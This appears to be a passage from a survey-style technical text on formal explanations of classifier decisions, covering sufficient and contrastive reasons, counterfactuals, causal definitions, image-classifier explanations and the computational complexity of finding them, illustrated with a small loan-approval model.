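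A lender that would rather not mention a feature can also use the order of deletion to its advantage. If it tries to delete that feature first, the feature will appear in the reason only if it is necessary. The applicant would receive a true and minimal reason, but could not infer from it that the missing feature played no part. To establish that, someone has to check whether the feature is in any minimal reason, which is harder.

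Sufficient reasons can be informative even when people can read the whole model. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey gives the example of a published decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no tests) for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis. In this tree, being over five years old and living in a rural area is sufficient for a positive diagnosis, so none of the symptoms it tests, such as a stiff neck or vomiting, makes any difference for such a patient. Another tree classifies positions in noughts and crosses. One of its paths tests five squares, but the contents of two of them are sufficient for the classification.

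### Inputs that never occur

The definition covers every possible combination of features, including some that never occur. In the lender's past data, everyone with a guarantor also had a good credit record. Suppose this always holds in the town. Then the input (1,1,0), the only counterexample to {x3}, is impossible. If the definition covers only possible inputs, the refused applicant's minimal reason shrinks from {x2, x3} to {x3}.

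Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, argue that a reason should only have to hold for inputs that can occur. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "drug A and not drug B" is needlessly long, since "drug A" covers the same patients. They treat impossible inputs as "don't care" cases, an idea from circuit design, so a reason may cover these inputs whatever the classifier outputs for them. They prove that every minimal reason under the old definition contains a minimal reason under the new one, so the shortest reason never gets longer.

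A drawback of this restriction is that explanations can't distinguish models that agree on every possible input. This follows from their requirement that reasons depend only on what the model does with possible inputs. The loan model f and its rival g = x3 agree on all six inputs that the town's rule allows, so they now have the same reasons for every applicant. The test data could not distinguish them either. Under the unrestricted definition, the refusal of (1,0,0) has the reason {x2, x3} for f but {x3} for g.

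A feature can be a sufficient reason even if the model never uses it. Take the approved applicant (1,1,1), and suppose the lender uses g. Every applicant in this town who has a guarantor also has a good record, so {x2} is sufficient for approval even though g ignores guarantors. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous. They eliminate them by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs to which a reason applies. "Has a guarantor" covers two possible inputs, (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). "Has a good record" covers these and two more, so it replaces the narrower reason.

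Gorji and Rubin had considered and rejected a rule like this because it can eliminate shorter reasons. They trained and tested a decision tree on records of 6,945 patients with head injuries, and found two minimal reasons for one of its predictions. The shorter one consisted of the patient's age group and two clinical findings. The longer one kept the findings but required only that the patient not be in either of two other age groups, so it covered more patients. They report both because the logic gives no grounds for preferring a shorter reason to a more general one.

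Gorji and Rubin's other case study, on noughts and crosses, shows that a constrained reason can have little to do with the model. For one position that the tree classified as a win for X, they found eight minimal reasons without constraints, 11 after ruling out squares that hold both symbols, and 46 after adding the rules on whose turn it is. One of the 46 is that three particular squares are empty and O holds a corner, with no reference to where any X is. They show that X must have won any finished game that fits this description, but their argument is about the game and applies equally to any classifier that gets such positions right.

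Usually no one supplies a list of constraints either. Researchers have learned constraints from training data, which does shorten the reasons, but a learned rule may have exceptions. For example, a rule might exclude applicants with a job, a guarantor and no credit record because none appeared in the data. The lender would then tell people that a missing record was sufficient for refusal, yet f would give the first such newcomer a loan. The unrestricted definition seems safer for an applicant who wants to know what the model responds to, even though it includes odd inputs.

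### Too many reasons, or too long a reason

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least ten of twenty favourable features. For an applicant with all twenty, any ten of them form a minimal reason, so there are 184,756 minimal reasons. Constraints between features can produce just as many reasons for a far simpler model. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that uses only its last feature, in a domain where that feature is 1 exactly when enough of the others are 1. With 21 features and a threshold of ten, there are again 184,756 reasons that don't mention the last feature, plus one that does. Comparing the reasons by coverage eliminates all except the one that mentions the last feature.

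A correct explanation can also be very long. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has at least one of thirty features. One feature is enough to explain an approval. A refusal has only one minimal reason, which lists all thirty missing features, because any feature left off the list could have led to approval. Gorji and Rubin acknowledge that such reasons may be too large to comprehend, and Bassan and colleagues report that critics find the strict definition too rigid.

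### Enough with high probability

The most common reply is to demand less than certainty. Let z be an input drawn at random from some distribution. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, S is a δ-sufficient reason if

P( f(z) = f(v) | zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S ) ≥ δ

In words, if we hold the features in S fixed and draw the others at random, the decision stays the same with probability at least δ. Setting δ = 1 gives the exact definition, provided every input has some chance of occurring. Choosing a smaller δ can make reasons considerably shorter. Marques-Silva shows that in the noughts-and-crosses tree with the two sufficient squares, fixing just one of them preserves the decision with probability 0.875 if all positions of the five squares are equally likely.

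How much relaxing the demand helps depends on the distribution. For the lender with thirty routes, if each missing feature is as likely to be present as absent, leaving one off the list cuts the probability of refusal to 1/2. If each is present in only 1% of applicants, independently of the rest, ten can be left off and the probability is still about 0.90. For some models, relaxing the demand hardly helps at all. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) discusses cases in which even mildly good δ-sufficient reasons must include almost all features.

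A more basic defect shows up in the loan model. Let each of the three features be an independent fair coin, and fix more and more facts about the refused applicant:

| Facts held fixed | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| x3 = 0 | 3/4 |
| x3 = 0 and x1 = 1 | 1/2 |
| x3 = 0 and x2 = 0 | 1 |

With no good record, she is refused unless she has both a job and a guarantor, so the probability of refusal is 3/4. Adding the true fact that she has a job lowers it to 1/2, because she then needs only a guarantor to get the loan. At δ = 0.7, {x3} is therefore a sufficient reason and {x1, x3} is not. Under the exact definition, adding a true fact about the applicant can't make a sufficient reason insufficient.

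The deletion procedure relied on the property that no longer holds. At δ = 0.7, if the procedure tries to delete x2 first, it keeps x2, because the remaining set {x1, x3} has probability 1/2. It then deletes x1, because {x2, x3} has probability 1, and keeps x3, because {x2} has probability 1/2. The result, {x2, x3}, is not minimal, because {x3} alone passes the threshold. A second pass would delete x2 here, but for other models, deleting any one feature can fail even though deleting two together succeeds. This makes minimal δ-sufficient reasons harder to find than exact ones, even for decision trees, as *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas and colleagues, 2022) proves.

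Bassan and colleagues show that the problem disappears in a global version, which averages the probability over all inputs instead of computing it for one. Fixing more features never lowers this average. In the loan model with fair coins, fixing the credit record preserves the decision with an average probability of 0.8125, and fixing the job as well raises this to 0.875. The global version is useful for describing the model as a whole, but the refused applicant asked about her own case, where fixing another feature lowered the probability.

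### Anchors and other heuristic rules

The checker needs a logical description of the model and may be unable to handle large models. Heuristic methods only need to run the model on many inputs. The best-known heuristic method for selecting features is Anchors, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018. An anchor is a rule such as "no good record, so refuse" that holds for a high share of sampled inputs. The method looks for a rule that is accurate enough and applies to as many inputs as possible.

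An Anchors rule resembles a δ-sufficient reason, except that Anchors estimates the probability from a sample, and nobody has proved a bound for all inputs. Gorji and Rubin add that Anchors has no counterpart to a prime implicant, so it can miss valid reasons with smaller coverage. Darwiche and Hirth describe its rules as approximations of sufficient reasons, which can be optimistic, leaving out features that a sufficient reason needs, or pessimistic, including features that it doesn't need.

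If the sample comes from the lender's records, it never contains (1,1,0). The rule "no good record, so refuse" then gets a perfect score, but it is optimistic for the loan model because it omits the guarantor. Marques-Silva gives a similar example of an unsound explanation that is consistent with both a declined and an approved bank loan application.

Where a checker is available, it can repair such a rule. If the rule is sufficient but too long, the deletion procedure can start from it instead of from the full set of features. If the rule is too short to be sufficient, the checker returns a counterexample. For {x3}, the counterexample is (1,1,0), which differs from the applicant's input only in the guarantor, x2. Adding x2 to the rule gives the exact reason.

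## What would have changed the decision

The refused applicant, (1,0,0), knows that having neither a guarantor nor a good credit record was enough for the refusal, but she would probably rather know what would have got her the loan. Anyone who has the complete list of one kind of answer can work out the other kind.

### Contrastive reasons

Let v again be the input to explain. A set of features Y is a contrastive reason for the decision f(v) if changing features in Y, and no others, can reverse the decision:

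there is an input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

A contrastive reason is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a contrastive reason. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues introduced minimal contrastive reasons in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), calling them contrastive explanations (CXps).

For the refused applicant, {x2} and {x3} are the minimal contrastive reasons, since f approves both (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). The approved applicant (1,1,1) would still be approved if she lost only one of her job, her guarantor and her good record. She would be refused only if she lost her good record and either her job or her guarantor.

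| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {x2, x3} | {x2} and {x3} |
| (0,0,0) | refuse | {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} | {x3} and {x1, x2} |
| (1,1,1) | approve | {x3} and {x1, x2} | {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} |

The last two columns determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. For (1,1,1), the minimal contrastive reasons are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Their minimal hitting sets are {x3} and {x1, x2}, so these are the minimal sufficient reasons.

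In general, if a set S shares no feature with some contrastive reason Y, then changing features in Y can reverse the decision while S stays fixed, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, then some input agrees with v on S but gets the other decision. The features on which that input differs from v form a contrastive reason that shares no feature with S. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive reason. The same argument with the roles swapped proves the other half.

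Ignatiev and his co-authors derived the result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. They add to the applicant's feature values the false statement that the model decided otherwise, which produces a contradiction. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that still produces the contradiction, and a contrastive reason, which Reiter's theorem relates to it, is a minimal set whose removal eliminates the contradiction.

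The duality can make answers much shorter. When the lender with thirty routes to approval refuses someone, the sufficient reason lists all thirty missing features, but each minimal contrastive reason is a single feature. But under the rule that requires ten of twenty features, an applicant with all twenty would have to lose eleven to be refused, so her approval has 167,960 minimal contrastive reasons, each with eleven features.

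The duality also explains Darwiche and Hirth's result about necessary features. A necessary feature belongs to every minimal sufficient reason, so changing it alone reverses the decision. The approved applicant has no necessary feature, so no change to a single feature would get her refused.

It is also a good check on answers found by eye. One example in the 2020 paper is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The user skips long texts and reads short ones if they open a new thread or are by a known author. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, the paper gives "short and new thread" as the only sufficient reason. If that were so, changing only the thread from new to follow-up would reverse the prediction. It doesn't, because the user also reads short follow-ups by known authors. The paper omits a second sufficient reason, "short and known author".

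### Three things called a counterfactual

A contrastive reason names features, but not the values they should take. This makes no difference with yes-or-no features, but someone whose income is too low also needs to know how much would be enough. Explanations that give those values are usually called "counterfactual", a term that covers at least three different claims.

The simplest answer is a single nearby input that gets a different decision. A 2018 method by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell searches for one by optimisation, trying to keep it close to the original input. For the refused applicant it might return (1,1,0), an applicant who differs from her only in having a guarantor. The explanation covers only that input, so it no longer applies if anything else about her changes before she reapplies.

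The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a stronger account around 1970, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* applies this account to classifiers by treating inputs as worlds and measuring the distance between two inputs by the number of features on which they differ.

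For the applicant (0,0,0), who has nothing in his favour, the sentence "if he had had a job or a good record, the lender would have approved him" is false. It would be true only if the model approved all the closest inputs that fit the if-clause. Those inputs are (1,0,0) and (0,0,1), each one change away, and the model approves only the second.

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues turn this into an explanation by finding all the inputs that reverse the decision at the smallest possible distance and joining them with "or". The refused applicant gets "a guarantor or a good record". The applicant (0,0,0) gets only "a good record", because a job and a guarantor together are two changes. That is true, but it leaves out getting a job and a guarantor, which he may find easier.

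Their own proposal is the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, or CFXp, which guarantees the new decision over a whole region of inputs. It consists of a set γ of features to change, an input y that supplies their new values and agrees with v on everything else, and a set δ of other features that must stay as they are. The condition is:

for every input x: if xᵢ = yᵢ for all i in γ and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in δ, then f(x) ≠ f(v)

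The set γ must also be minimal. The refused applicant has two such explanations. The first has γ = {x2}, y = (1,1,0) and δ = {x1}. This means that if she finds a guarantor and keeps her job, the model will approve her whatever happens to her credit record. The second has γ = {x3}, y = (1,0,1) and an empty δ. This means that if she has a good credit record, the model will approve her whether or not she has a job or a guarantor.

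| Applicant | One nearby input | All closest inputs | Conjunctive counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | (1,1,0), or else (1,0,1) | a guarantor or a good record | a guarantor, if she keeps her job; a good record, whatever else changes |
| (0,0,0) | (0,0,1) | a good record | a good record, whatever else changes; a job and a guarantor, whatever happens to the record |

The sets γ are exactly the minimal contrastive reasons, so only the guarantee is new. To compute the guarantee, one finds a minimal contrastive reason and an input y that reverses the decision, then finds a minimal sufficient reason for the decision on y. If the sufficient reason left out a changed feature, the applicant could undo that change and still get the new decision, so the contrastive reason wouldn't be minimal. The sufficient reason therefore contains all the changed features, and its other features form δ.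 For y = (1,1,0), the sufficient reason is {x1, x2}, so she has to keep her job.

### What the guarantee costs

The experiments covered 3,755 predictions on 21 tabular datasets, using tree ensembles (models that add up the votes of many decision trees) and small neural networks. On the tree ensembles, finding a conjunctive counterfactual took 2.1 seconds on average. Listing all the closest inputs hit the five-minute limit in 428 cases. The completed cases had 118 closest inputs on average and 17,697 at most, which is more than anyone is likely to read as an explanation.

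They also compared their method with three that return a single point: the one by Wachter and her co-authors, DiCE, and Growing Spheres. For each point, they computed a minimal sufficient reason for the new decision. If this reason omits a feature that the method changed, the change was unnecessary.

| Method | Features changed on average, trees | Features changed on average, networks | Points shown to include a needless change, trees | Points shown to include a needless change, networks |
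|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive counterfactuals | 2.0 | 2.1 | none | none |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 | 22.6% | 9.2% |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Wachter and co-authors | 20.6 | 20.1 | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The comparison in the last row is a little unfair, because that method minimises the total size of the changes, not their number. DiCE was also faster on the tree ensembles. Still, someone who follows DiCE's advice on a tree ensemble has more than a one in five chance of making a pointless change.

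The guarantee's usefulness depends on the model. On tree ensembles, 58% of the features could take any value without affecting the new decision. On neural networks, only 17% could, and in 22% of cases the region was a single point, so the guarantee added nothing. Choosing y further from the decision boundary raised the share of free features to 22% and reduced the share of single-point regions to 12%. The networks were tiny, with at most 1,121 parameters.

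### What European law asks for

The choice between these notions has some legal importance. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The administrative court in Vienna, which had to enforce that finding, asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do to comply.

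According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, since that is neither concise nor intelligible. A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

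This endorses contrastive answers, though cautiously ("could"), and it fits all three kinds of counterfactual. A lender could arguably comply by telling the refused applicant that a good record would have got her the loan. That is true, but it would also be true under the rival model g = x3, and it omits the route she could take by next week. A duty to list every minimal contrastive reason would fix this for the loan model, but not for a model with 167,960 such reasons.

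### Why her and not him

The applicant may instead want to know why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour, (1,1,0). In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) formalise such comparisons. They follow Peter Lipton's idea that a contrastive explanation should cite the causes of one outcome and the absence of corresponding causes of the other.

The answer consists of three formulas: θ, which is true of the first person; θ′, which is true of the second; and χ, the shared context, which is true of both. Together, θ and χ must guarantee the decision about the first person, and θ′ and χ must guarantee the decision about the second. Among the triples that meet these conditions, the definition selects those that mention features the fewest times and, among those, the ones with the longest shared context.

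For the applicant and her neighbour this gives

θ = no guarantor, θ′ = guarantor, χ = job and no good record

The shared context matters here because a guarantor doesn't help someone without a job. For the cousin, (0,0,1), the missing guarantor becomes part of the shared context, and the difference is the credit record.

If there is no second person, the asker wants to know why the model chose one class over another. Two reasonable definitions can then give different answers. Geibinger and colleagues give the example of a large white bird with webbed feet, no grey wing and a pouch under its beak. A classifier calls it a pelican because of the pouch. To count as a seagull, a bird must be small, have no pouch, and have either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet.

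The smallest change that makes this bird a seagull is to remove the pouch and make the bird smaller. But the shortest reason for being a seagull is "no pouch, small, grey wing", which also requires changing the wing. An explainer therefore has to minimise either the number of changes or the length of the reason. When the input fixes every feature and the alternative is "any other decision", minimising the changes gives a contrastive reason with as few features as possible.

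### Causes of an overdetermined approval

Calling a contrastive reason the cause of a decision can be misleading. The usual test for a cause, familiar from law, is whether the outcome would not have happened without it. The approved applicant would still have got the loan without any one of her features, so testing them one at a time implies that nothing caused her approval. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

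Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that covers such cases. It assumes a causal model, which consists of variables, equations for how they depend on one another, and a context that fixes the starting values. In the modified version that Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use, the fact that some variables X have the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if

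1. X = x and the outcome both occurred;
2. for some other values of X, the outcome would not have occurred, possibly while holding some further variables W at the values they actually had;
3. no proper subset of X meets condition 2.

The role of W is clearest in a well-known story by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

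The inputs of the loan model don't influence one another, so changing x3 leaves x1 and x2 at their actual values. Holding them there makes no difference, and W can be dropped from condition 2. Condition 2 then becomes the definition of a contrastive reason, and condition 3 makes that reason minimal. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves the same result for every classifier with independent inputs.

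The approval of (1,1,1) therefore has two causes, "job and good record" and "guarantor and good record". Halpern counts any part of a cause as a cause, so all three features caused the approval. This is a fairly weak sense of "cause", because it includes the guarantor, whose absence alone would not have changed the decision. The causes in this sense are the same as the relevant features defined earlier, those in at least one minimal sufficient reason.

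Halpern distinguishes explanations from causes, and defines an explanation relative to a set K of contexts that the asker considers possible. For X = x to explain an outcome, setting X to x must produce the outcome in every context in K, and no smaller part of X = x may do the same. K must also contain at least one context where X = x and the outcome occur together, and in every such context some part of X = x must belong to an actual cause of the outcome.

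If the inputs are independent and K contains all eight combinations, the explanations are exactly the minimal sufficient reasons. The approval of (1,1,1) then has two explanations, the good record alone and the job together with the guarantor. In this framework, causes correspond to contrastive reasons and explanations to sufficient reasons.

Small changes to the definition of explanation can exclude reasonable explanations. Chockler and Halpern criticise a simplified version by Ramaravind Mothilal and co-authors, in which the explanation must itself contain a complete cause in every context. Suppose any one of three voters can elect a candidate, and all three vote for the candidate. Only the three votes together are a cause, so the simplified version accepts only the three together as an explanation. By the same reasoning, a good record would no longer explain the approval of (1,1,1). Halpern's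 version accepts each vote as an explanation, which seems right, since one vote was enough.

The set K can shorten an explanation. Suppose the refused applicant takes it for granted that she has no guarantor, so K contains only the four inputs with x2 = 0. Then "no good record" explains the refusal by itself.

The guarantor stays in the explanation when K is restricted to the six combinations in the lender's data. One of them is (1,1,1), and taking away that applicant's good record gives (1,1,0), which f approves, so "no good record" doesn't explain the refusal by itself. Sufficient reasons restricted to the same six inputs dropped the guarantor and could no longer distinguish f from g. Halpern's definition still distinguishes them because it restricts the starting situations but not the changes one may try in them.

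### How much of a picture is enough

Chockler, Kelly and others have applied these definitions to image classifiers by treating each pixel as a feature that is either visible or masked, for example with black. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original label when only those pixels are visible, necessary if masking only those pixels changes the label, and complete if it is both. In each case the set must also be minimal. A 1-complete set adds any further pixels needed to restore the classifier's original confidence.

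The approach assumes that pixels are causally independent. Chockler and Halpern thought in 2024 that pixels might well be causally connected and that existing methods ignored any such connections. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defends the assumption, arguing that a hand held in front of a camera hides part of the scene but doesn't alter the other pixels, however strongly the pixels correlate. This seems right for questions about the classifier, because it computes its label from an array of numbers and can take any array as input.

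Computing exact answers for whole pictures is infeasible, so the tool ReX approximates them. It splits the picture at random into four rectangles, tests which combinations preserve the label, and splits the important rectangles again. After repeating this from different starting splits, it ranks the pixels, then uncovers them in that order until the original label returns. The resulting sufficient sets averaged between 3% and 5% of the picture.

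Kelly and Chockler ran ReX with three standard classifiers on three collections of photographs. Sufficient sets took up about 4% of the picture on average, and 1-complete sets about 53%. Every 1-complete set contains a necessary set, so a necessary set took up at most about half the picture on average. For one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set produced the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. The 1-complete set covered 82% of the photograph, and when the researchers masked it, the classifier labelled the rest "toilet seat".

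The 4% figure is easy to misread because "sufficient" is a weaker condition here than in the loan model. The set only has to produce the label when everything else is masked. Kelly and Chockler took a sufficient set for a photograph of a ladybird and added a handful of pixels from the same photograph, and the classifier changed its label to a young newt. In such cases, a set that guaranteed the label against every possible background would have to be larger, perhaps much larger.

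A sufficient set in this weaker sense is a contrastive reason for the blank picture, meaning a minimal set of pixels to uncover to obtain the label. Kelly and Chockler state that contrastive and sufficient explanations are equivalent, which can be true only on this reading. If both explanations start from the same input, the refused applicant is a counterexample, because her minimal sufficient reason is {x2, x3} and her contrastive reasons are {x2} and {x3}.

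It is harder to explain why a classifier found nothing than why it found something. If it finds no tumour in a brain scan, no small patch of the scan is enough to establish that there is none. Using probabilities can hide this problem, because nearly all scans in the general population are clear, and so almost any single pixel counts as an explanation with high probability. Chockler and Halpern suggest taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring near-certainty. The explanation then has to cover all the likely sites. A radiologist defends a negative finding in a similar way, by pointing to the most suspicious regions and describing what would have to look different for there to be a tumour.

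## How hard exact answers are to compute

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so questions about it can be answered by reading a table. Each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible inputs. Some combinations of model and question can be handled without checking every input, but there is strong evidence that for others every method will sometimes take about as long as checking them all.

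### Classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, here the size of the model. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size.

NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. "Can changing at most two features reverse this decision?" is in NP because one changed input proves the "yes", and a computer can check it by running the model. coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this set of features sufficient?" is in coNP because one counterexample proves the "no".

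"Is there a sufficient reason with at most two features?" seems harder than either, because even if someone proposes a set, we still have to show that it has no counterexample. Problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible response form the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. Most computer scientists believe that P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ are all different, and the hardness results below depend on this belief.

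The best-known NP-complete problem is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT solvers are programs that find such an assignment or prove that none exists. To check whether {x3} is sufficient for refusing the applicant (1,0,0), we give the solver the formula "x3 is false and f approves". It finds the counterexample (1,1,0), so {x3} is not sufficient. If we add "x2 is false", the formula has no solution, so {x2, x3} is sufficient. Solvers can take exponential time, but they are often fast on formulas that come up in practice.

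### What each question costs

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how hard it is to answer several questions about trees, linear models and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to tree ensembles, which add up the votes of many trees. For smallest reasons, the formal question is whether a reason with at most k features exists.

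| Model | Is this set sufficient? | One minimal reason, sufficient or contrastive | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | P | polynomial time | P | P |
| Decision tree | P | polynomial time | NP-complete | P |
| Tree ensemble | coNP-complete | one hard check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | one hard check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

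The middle column follows from the first because the deletion procedure finds a minimal reason with one check per feature. The procedure also works for contrastive reasons, since a set of features is contrastive exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient.

The loan model shows where the surprising difference in the row for decision trees comes from. As a tree, it first tests the credit record and approves if it is good. Otherwise it refuses if the applicant has no job, and if he has one, it approves only if he also has a guarantor. Two leaves therefore approve, and the applicant (0,0,0) must change {x3} to reach the first or {x1, x2} to reach the second. His smallest contrastive reason is {x3}, the smaller set. A tree with a thousand leaves yields at most a thousand such sets, so finding the smallest is quick.

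A smallest sufficient reason is a smallest hitting set of these sets. Finding one is NP-complete in general, and Barceló and colleagues prove that it remains so when the sets come from a decision tree.

Linear models avoid the problem because their features can be ranked. The loan model is also linear, since it approves exactly when x1 + x2 + 2x3 is at least 2. For the refused applicant, a good record would add 2 to the score and a guarantor 1, while her job already counts in her favour. To find a smallest sufficient reason, we fix the features in that order until the rest can no longer raise the score to 2. We have to fix both the record and the guarantor, because if we fixed only the record, her job and a guarantor could still bring the score to 2.

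Exact answers are hard to compute for neural networks because a network can compute any logical formula. For example, if x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it acts as an "and". A fast method for checking sufficiency in every network would therefore solve SAT quickly.

The ranking of trees and linear models reverses if we ask how many inputs keep the decision the same when certain features are fixed. If all inputs are equally likely, this count gives the probability in a δ-sufficient reason. Computing it takes polynomial time for trees but is #P-complete for linear models. Most researchers believe #P, a class of counting problems, is harder than Σ₂ᵖ. An efficient method can approximate the count for linear models, but probably not for networks.

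Combining even a few simple models can make exact explanations hard to compute. Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove that checking sufficiency is coNP-complete for just two linear models that vote together, and that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five. The problem is easier for a fixed number of decision trees. With k trees of m leaves each, an algorithm can check every combination of one leaf per tree in about mᵏ steps. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, while 100 trees with eight leaves each give about 10⁹⁰. For exact explanations, a few deep trees are therefore better than many shallow ones, although small trees look simpler.

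These are all worst-case results, a limitation that Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiments on conjunctive counterfactuals described earlier, explanations for tree ensembles took about two seconds on average, even though the problems are hard in theory. The table is a better guide to which questions will become slow to answer as models grow than to how long a particular one will take.

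### One problem with four value functions

Bassan and colleagues, in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that all these searches have the same form. Each looks for a smallest or subset-minimal set S such that

v(S) ≥ δ

where v is a value function that gives every set of features a number between 0 and 1. For a sufficient reason, v(S) is the probability that defines a δ-sufficient reason. For a contrastive reason, it is the probability that the decision changes if we draw the features in S at random and fix the others. Both have a local version, for one input, and a global version, which averages over all inputs.

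Three properties of v determine how hard the search is:

- v is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it.
- v is supermodular if a feature's gain, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), never shrinks as S grows.
- v is submodular if that gain never grows as S grows.

For the loan model with three fair coins as features, here is what happens to the sufficient value function when we also fix the job:

| Already fixed | Gain for the refused applicant (1,0,0) | Gain in the global average |
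|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.125 | 0.031 |
| credit record | −0.25 | 0.063 |
| guarantor | 0 | 0.063 |
| both | 0 | 0.125 |

The applicant's column has none of the three properties, because it contains losses and its gains sometimes fall and sometimes rise as we fix more features. The global column has no losses, and its gains only increase. This fits the general result that the global sufficient value function is always monotone, and is supermodular if the features are independent.

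Averaging removes the losses because other people's gains outweigh one person's loss. Among the four possible applicants without a good record, fixing the job lowers the probability of the actual decision from 3/4 to 1/2 for (1,0,0). But it raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for (1,1,0), and from 3/4 to 1 for the two applicants without a job.

Monotonicity makes the deletion procedure reliable again. For a decision tree with independent features, the procedure finds a minimal global δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time, whereas finding a minimal local one is NP-hard. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the procedure finds a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, because computing v only requires running the model on the data.

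Finding the smallest global reason is harder, but a greedy method that keeps adding the most useful feature can approximate it. If features are independent, the global contrastive value function is submodular, meaning that a feature adds less when more features are already included. So if k more features would be enough to reach the threshold, at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy method closes at least that much at each step, so its answer is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For sufficient reasons the guarantee is weaker, because some features become useful only once others are fixed. For local reasons, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

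The method for datasets is fast partly because it leaves out inputs outside the data. If v uses only the lender's records, it never involves the input (1,1,0), and the loan model f and the alternative model g = x3 have identical value functions.

Global questions are not always easier either. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies sets of features that determine the decision for every input. Only one such set is minimal, and it contains every feature that can change the decision. This set is {x1, x2, x3} for f and {x3} for g.

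For a tree, we can find this set in polynomial time by looking for pairs of leaves with opposite decisions whose paths conflict on only one feature. For a linear model, deciding whether a given set is enough in this sense is coNP-complete. A feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other weights falls just short of the threshold, and finding one is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. So although linear models are easier than trees to explain one decision at a time, they are harder to explain as a whole.

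### Checking a network with a verifier

For neural networks, a program called a verifier can replace the SAT solver. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces that output. To check whether a set of pixels is sufficient, we fix those pixels, let the others vary and forbid any other label.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes. On the input (0,1,1), the network gives the first class a score of 15 and the second a score of 46. Suppose the second and third inputs are fixed and the first can vary between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such intervals through to the output gives scores of 15 to 22 for the first class and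 46 to 55 for the second. The intervals don't overlap, so the second class always scores higher and the two fixed inputs are sufficient to determine the decision.

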